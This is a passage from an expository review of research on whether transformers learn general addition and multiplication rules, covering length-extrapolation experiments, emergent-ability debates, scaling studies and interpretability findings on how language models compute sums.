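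Relative positions give the model the distance between two tokens without changing the text. Sabbaghi and colleagues credit Jelassi and colleagues (2023) with first showing that this helps with longer sums. In their own experiment, a model trained on up to five digits stayed accurate on much longer sums, though its accuracy declined gradually as the numbers grew and it failed abruptly at 50 digits. They attributed the gradual decline to longer carry chains. They had padded every number on the left to the same width, which kept matching digits a constant distance apart. The model failed abruptly at 50 digits because it had come to rely on this padding, and only the 50-digit numbers had none. It also produced all the digits of the answer at once, so this success doesn't carry over directly to a model that writes from left to right.

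In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) achieved the longest extrapolation. Their "Abacus" embeddings encode how far each digit is from the start of its number. They wrote all numbers in reverse, so every ones digit received the same value, every tens digit the next, and so on. They trained 16-layer models on 20 million sums of up to 20 digits, using one graphics card for a day. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, the standard architecture with these embeddings averaged 92.9 per cent accuracy.

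McLeish and colleagues then raised this to 99.1 per cent by feeding the input back in at every layer and running some of the layers more than once, a design known as a looped transformer. Looping suits a procedure like carrying, which repeats one step many times. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lets the number of loops grow with the size of the problem, and its models also extrapolated better than ordinary transformers.

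Even the Abacus result depends on what training covered. During training, position values started from a random number between 1 and 100, so a 20-digit number could use values up to 119. The model had therefore been trained on every position value needed for a 100-digit sum, though never on a sum of that length. McLeish and colleagues say that the method can't go beyond the positions it has trained on. Random digits are also a weak test of carrying. Fewer than one in a thousand random 100-digit sums contain five consecutive columns that each add up to 9, so a model with a short carry window could score over 99 per cent.

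| Study | What the model received | Longest training sums | Result on longer sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Plain digits | Various | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Place-value labels | 15 digits | 0 per cent at 20 digits |
| Zhou and colleagues | Index hints, usual order | Under 50 digits | No success at 50 digits with the longest carries |
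| Zhou and colleagues | Index hints, reversed | Over 40 digits | Most models perfect at 50 digits with the longest carries |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | Relative positions and padding | 5 digits | Gradual decline, then failure at 50 digits |
| McLeish and colleagues | Abacus embeddings, reversed | 20 digits | 92.9 per cent on average up to 100 digits |
| McLeish and colleagues | The same, with looped layers | 20 digits | 99.1 per cent on average up to 100 digits |

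### Short programs for transformers

The compression argument depends on the language used to state a rule. For transformers, Zhou and colleagues proposed RASP-L, a version of the programming language RASP, in which each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A program can apply a function to every token separately or gather information from earlier tokens, as attention does. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also forbids most arithmetic on positions. A program can move to the next or previous position, or check which of two positions comes first, but it can't halve a position or subtract one from another.

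Their conjecture is that a transformer that has mastered its training examples will probably extrapolate to longer ones if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer could solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program solves it.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits the training examples but fails on longer ones.

The third condition excludes functions like Kripke's quus. Random sums don't meet it, because a program that looks only a few columns ahead correctly answers nearly all of them.

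Plain addition fails the second condition. To find the digits for a column, a program has to calculate their positions from the lengths of the numbers, which RASP-L doesn't allow. With index hints, the program can search for a letter instead. Reversed addition with these hints has a short program, since each step needs only the current column and the one just finished. Addition in the usual order needs a much longer program, because it has to resolve the whole carry chain before writing the first digit.

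This matches the results with the longest carries, where only the reversed order extrapolated. It also led to a successful prediction that, if shortcuts were the obstacle in the usual order, training on sums with many long carry chains would remove it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues first chose the length of the carry chain, with every length equally likely, and then generated a sum to fit. After this training, models with index hints extrapolated in the usual order too, even on the longest chains, although the amount of data had not changed.

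The conjecture has some weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues classed a task as hard when they could not write a short program for it, and someone else might find one. They present the conjecture as a way to predict results and don't claim that trained models contain these programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer starts out as a chaotic mixture of many computations and may not find the right one. Altabaa and colleagues found an exception for a related language, C-RASP, which describes attention as simple averaging. C-RASP predicts that transformers will struggle to follow a chain of references through a text, yet small transformers in their experiments learned to do this and extrapolated to longer inputs.

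The conjecture does not involve model size. If it is right, there is no more reason to expect extrapolation from a large transformer that reads plain digits than from a small one. That would count against the strong view, unless varied text gives a large model some other way to line up digits.

### Formal results on training length

Theorists have recently begun to calculate how long the training examples need to be. A transformer of fixed size and limited precision can compute only a finite number of different functions. So there is some length *C* such that any two of these functions that agree on all inputs up to length *C* agree on all inputs. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derived an upper bound on *C*. This limits the quus problem for the transformers they studied. If one of these transformers can compute the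 right function, any other that matches the function on all inputs up to length *C* will also match it on longer ones.

Training data never includes every input up to a given length, so Henry and colleagues also worked out how the number of examples trades off against their length. Suppose that a model fits *N* random training strings of up to *K* symbols, from an alphabet of *s* symbols. With high probability, its error rate on strings of any greater length is at most

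*A* / (*N* × *a*(*K*)),

where *A* depends on the size of the models and on how certain the guarantee has to be. The term *a*(*K*) is the chance of at least *C* successes in *K* independent tries, each of which succeeds with probability 1/*s*.

With two symbols and *C* = 10, for example, training strings shorter than 10 give no guarantee, however many there are. At a length of 10, *a*(*K*) is 1/1,024, because all ten tries have to succeed. At 20 it is 0.59, so doubling the length cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. At 30 it is 0.98, which reduces the number needed by less than half again. Short strings rarely contain the events that distinguish the right function from other candidates, and once most strings contain them, extra length helps little. Similarly, no number of three-digit sums can show what happens in a carry chain of five columns.

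These formulas can't predict how long the sums in GPT-5's training data would have to be. The bound on *C* grows exponentially with features such as the width of the attention heads, so it is enormous for any real language model. The theorem also assumes a model with no position information, and it replaces ordinary training with a random choice among all the settings that fit the data. The advice in the paper's subtitle, that a few long strings can beat many short ones, may still apply to real models. If so, adding more short sums to the training data could do very little for 15-digit addition, while adding a handful of long ones might help a lot. But with those long sums in the training data, 15-digit addition would be interpolation rather than extrapolation.

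*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) calculates what share of all possible weight settings, within fixed limits, solves a task perfectly on inputs of length *n*. Training has to find one of these settings. Their share stays constant as *n* grows if the task is to report the first symbol of the input, but shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*³ if the task is to report the symbol at a position given in the input. Inputs ten times as long therefore reduce the share to a thousandth of its size. In this second task, the model multiplies small errors in the weights by the position or its square, so errors that do no harm at early positions draw attention to the wrong token at distant ones.

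Zhu and Chiang's experiments with one-layer models were consistent with this. Models trained on inputs of up to 51 symbols still reported the first symbol perfectly at 511, but scored only 60 per cent when the task was to look up a given position, where guessing would score 50. Zhu and Chiang then changed the model so that the larger source of error no longer grew with length, which improved the share to 1/*n* and the score to 85 per cent. Addition needs this kind of lookup for every digit. Training may therefore find weights that line up digits well enough at the trained lengths but not at longer ones, even though weights that work for both exist.

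### Multiplication

A transformer can fail to learn multiplication even for numbers of the lengths it was trained on. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, using 80,800 examples. They wrote the numbers in reverse so the models could start with the ones digit. Models with 2 and 12 layers each got less than 1 per cent of the answers right. The 2-layer model did no better on its training examples.

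With *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ for the digits of the two numbers, counted from the ones digit, and *r*ₖ for the carry out of column *k*, the running sum for column *k* is

*m*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ (over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*) + *r*ₖ₋₁.

The model writes the last digit of *m*ₖ and carries the rest. In this multiplication, a middle column needs up to four products and the carry can be as high as 35, whereas addition needs only two digits per column and never carries more than 1.

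The failing models quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between. They got about 80 per cent of individual digits right but almost never got a whole answer right. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had settled into a partial solution that ignored some of the digits the middle columns depend on, and that no small change to the weights would improve it.

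They then trained the 2-layer model to produce the running sum for each column from its internal values, as well as to predict the answer, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy. Another version reached 100 per cent by training on examples that included the written steps, which the researchers removed a few at a time until only the question and answer remained. Both results show that the architecture was already able to hold a solution.

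Bai and colleagues say that scaling does not help, but a 12-layer model is tiny by current standards. They also cite, as another failure, a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 per cent after fine-tuning, though this is much closer to success than to 1 per cent. Their own experiments don't test extrapolation, because all the problems had four-digit factors.

Most of the evidence on longer factors comes from models that had special help. Sabbaghi and colleagues used position information designed for multiplication, and a model trained to multiply three-digit numbers by numbers of up to five digits could also multiply them by 20-digit numbers. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote multiplication circuits for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, and ran them on factors of up to 6 digits. All ten circuits solved every test problem with factors of 13 to 20 digits, whereas LoRA with the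 same budget scored 0.5 and 0.4 per cent. But on a laptop's graphics chip, three of the five Qwen circuits failed on an example that all five had solved on the original hardware.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that researchers have misidentified the source of the difficulty, and that digits that must be combined are far apart only because the problem is written on a single line. When multiplication is laid out as a two-dimensional grid of digit products, it needs only repeated steps between neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This agrees with the addition results, where a better layout or better position information helped most. But a language model has to work with numbers as they appear in its text, which is usually on a single line.

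### What the two views can take from this

The Abacus models were trained by ordinary gradient methods on sums of up to 20 digits and could add numbers five times as long. This would refute the weak view if it meant that neural networks can only ever interpolate. But the forum commenter's weak view is only about what more parameters and data will do, and McLeish and colleagues changed neither. Instead, they gave the model information about which digits belonged in the same column.

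Every successful extrapolation described here depended on similar help, either a letter in front of each digit, padding to a fixed width or a special embedding. Without such help, transformers trained on sums usually failed within a few digits of their longest examples, as the weak view predicts. The strong view therefore needs the further assumption that a large model trained on ordinary text will learn without this help to line up digits at any length. It might learn this from columns of figures and computer code, neither of which was in the training data for most of the models in these experiments. But numbers in ordinary text also start with the highest digit, which makes the rule harder to learn.

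Multiplication is a problem for both views. On the weak view, success at the trained lengths is the easy part, but going from 2 layers to 12 made no difference to how well models multiplied at those lengths. Against the strong view, training didn't find a better solution, even though it would have fit into two layers and lowered the loss considerably.

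## Whether larger models extrapolate further

If enough scale produces a general rule, larger models trained on the same short problems should do better on long ones. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, using Google's LaMDA language models and two tasks other than addition. The first was parity, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. The second was running a short Python program in which every line sets a variable to true or false, and giving the last variable's value. As with school addition, a person could do either task one step at a time while remembering the result so far.

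They fine-tuned each of four LaMDA models, already trained on ordinary text, to answer directly. The models had 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. For parity, the training strings had 10 to 21 bits and the test strings up to 40. The training programs had three to eight lines and the test programs up to 19. All four models did almost perfectly at the trained lengths and then failed in much the same way on longer problems, although the largest had over 250 times as many parameters as the smallest.

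For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained another model on programs with the lines in random order. It could only guess from clues such as which operations appeared, yet on long programs it did about as well as the models trained on ordered lines. In a second parity test, every string had 30 bits and only the number of 1s changed. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range but on average no better than guessing outside it. Anil and colleagues think the models counted the 1s all at once and learned whether each count was odd or even, which doesn't help with counts that weren't in the training data.

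"Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models" concluded that increasing parameters, data and compute does not make fine-tuned models generalize to longer inputs. This is evidence against the strong view, but parity is a harsh test because changing any one bit changes the answer, whereas most digits of a sum depend on only two or three columns.

Training the models to write out their steps first didn't solve the problem. The researchers got a different result when they skipped fine-tuning and prompted a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model with a few short problems solved step by step. They reworded parity as a story about people flipping a coin. After examples with only a few flips, the model could write out correct solutions for as many as 20. When they also fine-tuned it on prompts of this kind, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant, as one would expect of a model that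 follows a rule but occasionally makes mistakes. Anil and colleagues list this method as one that improves with scale, but they rely on an earlier paper for that claim and didn't compare model sizes themselves. Adding worked examples to fine-tuning also made little difference on the Python programs.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Another argument for the strong view was that abilities seemed to appear all at once as models grew. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it from the smaller models' scores. They list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the four- and five-digit versions as emerging in the largest GPT-3. Proponents of the strong view could take these to be the sizes at which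 a model acquires an algorithm.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces the jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *L* digits right with probability *p*^*L*. The table applies this formula to five imaginary models of increasing size, with accuracy per digit rising 15 percentage points from each model to the next.

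| Model | Digits right | Average wrong digits in a 5-digit answer | Whole 5-digit answers right | Whole 15-digit answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| B | 45% | 2.75 | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| C | 60% | 2.0 | 7.8% | 0.05% |
| D | 75% | 1.25 | 23.7% | 1.3% |
| E | 90% | 0.5 | 59.0% | 20.6% |

The number of wrong digits falls linearly, but exact match on five-digit answers stays low for the first three models and then rises sharply. On a test of 2,000 problems with 15-digit answers, model C would solve about one, and models A and B would almost certainly solve none.

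Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Exact-match scores showed the familiar jump with model size. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement with size became smooth. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. They acknowledge that the formula is only approximate, since digits are not independent (one missed carry can spoil several).

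Wei and colleagues had already raised the same possibility. On six tasks, they found that the loss was falling at model sizes where scores were still close to chance. They considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two collections of exam questions, performance still rose sharply once training loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring.

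Others object to edit distance itself. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and did not track exact match well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. But the size of the error is no better a guide to the model's method. If the right answer is 10,000, 9,999 is off by only 1 but probably comes from missing a chain of carries. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

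Neither side's evidence can show whether models interpolate between examples or use an algorithm. Accuracy per digit would rise smoothly if a model had more and more examples close to each problem, but also if it applied the rule with fewer and fewer errors. A jump in accuracy could mean that a model had learned the rule, or only that it had learned to read numbers split into irregular tokens, as Gwern suggested for GPT-3. These results also don't test extrapolation, because web text contains many four-digit sums.

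### Addition at several sizes

Nogueira and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained four sizes of T5 on numbers of up to 50 digits, with place-value labels, and then ran their 60-digit test on each. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| T5 model | Addition, usual order | Addition, reversed | Subtraction, usual order | Subtraction, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
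| 220 million | 86.2 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| 770 million | 44.2 | 0.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 billion | 98.8 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 86.5 |

Only the largest model did well in every column. This is some of the best evidence that size helps with extrapolation, and Nogueira and colleagues took it as a sign that larger models might do better outside their training data. But the 3-billion-parameter model was among those that scored zero on 20-digit sums after training on up to 15 digits. Its size helped only when the training numbers were very long and the test numbers were a fifth longer. Adding data of the same lengths did not help. A 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits got between 20 and 50 per cent of 60-digit problems right, whether it had 100,000 or 10 million training examples.

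The 770-million-parameter model also did worse than the 220-million-parameter one, which suggests that the results were partly due to chance. Changing only the random seed used to generate the training data could shift accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who proposed RASP-L) studied this role of chance more closely in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024). They trained small transformers from scratch on reversed sums of up to 40 digits with index hints, and compared several ways of encoding positions. With the best encoding, the most accurate of ten 25-million-parameter models got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. The ten models differed only in their random starting weights. All were perfect on the trained lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit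 sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training data had a similar effect.

Model size had no consistent effect in these experiments. A 5-million-parameter model reached 80 per cent on 100-digit sums and beat one with 268 million. When the models were trained on up to 40 digits, the larger model did better under two of the four position schemes and worse under the other two. The larger models were also not noticeably less dependent on luck.

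The length of the training sums mattered far more than model size. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits could not go beyond 10. Those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. The models trained on the shortest sums had the most examples, 120 million compared with 30 million for the longest. This fits Henry and colleagues' theoretical result that a few long examples can help more than many short ones. The index hints also helped the models reach 100 digits, because the hints in training came from random places in a fixed sequence of 102 symbols, enough to label every column of a 100-digit sum.

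### Hundreds of runs at each size

With only one run at each size, it is hard to tell the effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, therefore trained 200 models at each size, differing only in random seed. They trained the models on reversed addition with index hints, using sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit sums. One series varied the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12 in six-layer models, and the other varied the number of layers from 1 to 12 with eight heads per layer.

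None of the smallest models could add 40-digit numbers. Highly successful runs first appeared at two heads or three layers. At many sizes from there on, models did either well or badly on the longer sums, with few in between. As the models grew, more runs met the threshold for success, which was getting at least 20 per cent of the 40-digit sums right, and the successful runs became more accurate. Some runs still failed even at the largest sizes.

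A gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump. Suppose that 40 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 36 per cent chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and might conclude that the ability emerges between the two. The researcher also has a 16 per cent chance of seeing the reverse, which would look much like the dip in Nogueira and colleagues' table. Zhao and colleagues plotted the most common score at each size and found a sharp jump, while the average score rose more smoothly.

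They also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. For each test sum, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged this over all the sums. This measure is continuous, so a nearly correct model would score nearly as well as a correct one, but the two groups remained. This counts against the view that continuous scoring always makes jumps disappear. It also counts against the idea that each ability emerges at a fixed model size, because a few small models had already learned what most models learned only at larger sizes.

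Some networks may be too shallow to extrapolate at all. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on counting from one number to another, training models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and testing them at 60. One-layer models counted almost perfectly at the trained lengths, but all of them failed at 60, at every width tested. In four-layer models, the average score fell at first as width increased and then recovered, because the share of successful runs did the same. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model can extrapolate.

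These results support a modest form of the strong view, in which a larger model is more likely to learn a solution that works beyond the training lengths. But 40 digits is only five more than 35, and the models had index hints and reversed digits. Judging by their dimensions, the largest had roughly 40 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than GPT-3. The experiment doesn't show whether the successful models would have worked at 60 digits, or whether the chance of success keeps rising at much larger sizes.

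A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that size may not determine which rule a model learns. They trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" All the training questions fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary, which is correct English, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules gave different questions for the test sentences. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Since short sums also fit rules like quus, a larger model might only apply a wrong rule more reliably.

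### Borrowing length from related tasks

All the addition models trained from scratch so far saw nothing but sums, so they could not benefit from other tasks as a model trained on web text might. Cai, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolation by Association*, tested whether practice at a related task can extend the length of sums a model can handle. They trained six-layer transformers on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. With only these sums to learn from, the models failed on longer ones. The researchers then mixed in one of these related tasks, with numbers of up to 32 digits:

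- subtraction, also with reversed digits
- a pair of simpler tasks, one of which was to add each column and ignore carries, and the other to mark the columns that receive a carry.

After either kind of joint training, the best models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although they had trained on addition only up to 16 digits. Beyond 32 digits, accuracy stayed low. When the additional task was to copy the first number, the range did not increase, so training on long inputs was not enough by itself. The results again varied a good deal between five random seeds. Transfer worked best when neither task's longest numbers were more than about twice as long as the other's.

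Whether this is extrapolation depends on what counts as covered by the training data. The models had no examples of 17- to 32-digit sums, so it is extrapolation by the test of held-out lengths. But the two simpler tasks together cover nearly everything that such a sum requires. For 147 + 255, adding without carries gives 392, and marking the columns that receive a carry gives 110. Adding these two results, again without carrying, gives 402, the right answer. The models had practised both tasks at 32 digits and only had to combine them, as they had learned to do on short sums. The limit at 32 digits is also consistent with a method tied to the lengths in the training tasks, rather than a rule for numbers of any length.

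This complicates the forum commenter's prediction about GPT-5. Suppose a model's training data contained no additions of 10 or more digits but plenty of 15-digit subtractions. If the model could add 15-digit numbers, the prediction would have come true, but the model might still fail at 30 digits. To show that a model had learned a general rule, one would have to test it on numbers longer than those in any related task in its training data.

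Some evidence suggests that language models get help of this kind from ordinary text. Cai and colleagues took copies of SmolLM-360M, a small open model trained on text and code, from points in its pretraining between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps, and fine-tuned each copy on short reversed sums. None could do reversed addition before fine-tuning, but afterward the later copies handled longer sums than the earlier ones. The strong view would predict this improvement with more pretraining, which is one part of scale. The result is also consistent with the weak view if the later copies had simply seen more long numbers, and it comes from one small model.

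Two earlier studies found different effects from pretraining. Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained T5 on 1,000 sums in base 19, which it had probably hardly ever seen, and it got 97.6 per cent of new sums right at lengths equivalent to 15 decimal digits. The same network without pretraining got none right. So pretraining can supply something more general than remembered sums, although this test included no sums longer than those used in training. Anil and colleagues found in preliminary experiments on parity and Python programs that starting from a pretrained model often gave about the same results on long problems as starting from random weights. Perhaps pretraining helps only with tasks that resemble something in the pretraining text.

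### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports the experiment described in the forum comment, in which developers remove long additions from a large body of text, train language models of several sizes on the rest, and test them on the removed lengths. Anil and colleagues tested large models, but not on addition. The studies that trained models on addition from scratch fully controlled the training data, but their largest model had 268 million parameters.

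Supporters of the strong view can therefore say that nobody has tested it at the scale it is about. They can also point to a case Wei and colleagues describe. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did clearly better than chance without the suggested changes. But this test was about word meaning and did not involve longer inputs.

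Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) provide the nearest substitute with larger pretrained models in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They removed a block of sums from the training data instead of a range of lengths. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers below 100. When the training set was a random 70 per cent of these sums, the model got the rest right. They then trained it on everything except the 441 sums in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. The training data still included more than 95 per cent of the sums, but the model failed in the middle of the missing block and succeeded only near its edges. A block with sides half as long caused no failures, since every sum in it was close to some training example.

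This looks very much like the weak view's gaps between examples, but it also tests whether the model can apply what it learned in one column to another, which longer sums require. Removing the block removed every sum with a 4 or 5 in the tens place of both numbers, so the model never saw 5 + 5 in the tens column, although it saw it many times in the units column. A model that had learned a general rule could still add 5 + 5 in the tens column, because the same rule applies in every column, including those further left than any in training.

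The gap remained in larger models. A version of GPT-2 almost three times as large did somewhat better on blocks of this size or larger, but Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also had gaps. The gaps persisted when Hu and colleagues extended the range of numbers to 200 and then 500 and enlarged the missing block in proportion. Even in modular addition, with a setup like the one that produces grokking, test accuracy stayed well below training accuracy when part of the table was left out. The rotation method described by Nanda and colleagues may therefore form only when the training examples are spread over the whole table.

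However, Hu and colleagues could only remove sums from the fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5's pretraining data surely included 50 + 50, and the model could presumably add such numbers before fine-tuning. If it then failed on them, fine-tuning must have damaged or overridden an ability it already had. The gaps show what models learn from a narrow set of sums late in training, which may differ from what they learn when sums are scattered through a vast amount of other text. The same doubt applies to Anil and colleagues' LaMDA models, and is the main reason fine-tuning cannot replace the missing experiment.

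## How trained language models compute a sum internally

Researchers have examined what happens inside several open models while they add, and Anthropic has done the same with one of its commercial models. All of this work covers direct answers. A rule in the weights that worked for any number of columns would support the strong view more directly than test scores can.

The studies rely on three methods. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a fact, such as the last digit of the answer, from the model's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To find out what it does use, researchers can set some neurons to zero or to their average values and see which answers go wrong. They can also run the model on two prompts and copy some of the internal values from the second run into the first. If the model then gives the second prompt's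 answer to the first prompt, those values must have affected the answer.

### Where the answer forms

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. Given the prompt "306 + 136 =", the model predicts the answer at the equals sign, so it has to bring information about both operands there and combine it.

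Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, followed this process through the 44 layers of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from EleutherAI. They used nostalgebraist's 2020 technique for converting the values at an intermediate layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. The numbers in their sums went up to 520, so each was a single token. Number tokens began to gain probability around layer 9. Attention heads brought in the operands mostly between layers 9 and 21, and the plus sign at layer 37. The right answer emerged around layers 35 to 40, but its probability rose sharply only in the last layer.

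When all the numbers were below 100, the answer appeared as early as layer 26 and was the top prediction by about layer 33. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums. Possibly, larger numbers need more steps, in which case the model would eventually run out of layers. The model solved at most 12 per cent of three-number problems, such as 75 + 16 − 48. In 62 per cent of these problems, the researchers found at most one operand reaching the equals sign. But their method can miss operands. It often found only one in two-number sums too, although the model must have used both.

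### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models neither use an algorithm nor retrieve memorized answers when they do arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. The problems covered all four basic operations and used only numbers that fit in one token, which for Llama 3 8B meant numbers up to 1,000.

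In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the operands and the operator to the equals sign, and neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. With everything outside this circuit fixed at average values, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by its score for the right answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one was active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all numbers in that range. Others responded to even operands, to operands of a certain size, or to answers with a particular remainder when divided by 5.

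Together, such neurons can single out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one neuron favours 150 to 180, a second favours even numbers, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three patterns. A fourth neuron that favours 140 to 165 leaves 158, the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy probably did not fall further because several types of neuron support each answer. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but their neurons gave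 the right answer slightly less support in total.

The researchers also looked at copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on neurons of this kind, and the final set built up gradually. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. In grokking, by contrast, a rule replaces memorized answers. The gradual development in Pythia fits the weak view's account of steady improvement, at least for one model on numbers that its training data covered well.

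### Numbers on circles

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked at how models represent the numbers themselves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model got 99.7 per cent of new sums right. (This group is separate from the two earlier ones whose first author is also called Zhou.)

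Some parts of the network raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer. Other parts raised the score of every second, fifth or tenth number. Zhou and colleagues described both patterns as waves along the number line. Long waves give the rough size of the answer, and short ones give its remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10. The researchers then removed one kind of wave at a time from the outputs of the attention heads, the neurons or both.

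| Removed | From attention heads | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 99.1% correct | 35.9% correct | 5.9% correct |
| Short waves | 78.4% correct | 98.1% correct | 27.1% correct |

Removing the long waves from the neurons left the last digit of the answers correct, but the answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention heads caused errors of less than 6. This is good evidence that the model computes the size of the sum and its last digit partly separately.

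Pretraining on text was important. The same network, trained on sums from scratch, had no prominent short waves and reached 94.4 per cent, with many answers off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54 per cent from scratch, but 100 per cent in all five runs when it started with a pretrained model's number embeddings. The pretrained model had evidently learned something about numbers from ordinary text that made addition easier to learn, which is part of what the strong view predicts for varied data. However, the test sums were a random tenth of all pairs up to 260, so the test still measured interpolation.

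The study also found that wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on these sums were always off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues took this as a hint that the commercial models use similar waves. But missed carries could also explain the pattern, since missing a carry makes an answer wrong by 10 or 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed a full method of addition for three models that nobody had fine-tuned on sums. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. In their account, a model places each number on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round, and also along a straight line. The circles and the line together form a kind of helix. The model adds by combining the angles, much as the small network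 of Nanda and colleagues does when it adds modulo 113. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Steps in the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle of 100 is enough here in principle, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small inaccuracy gives the wrong answer. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10, which makes the last digit much more reliable.

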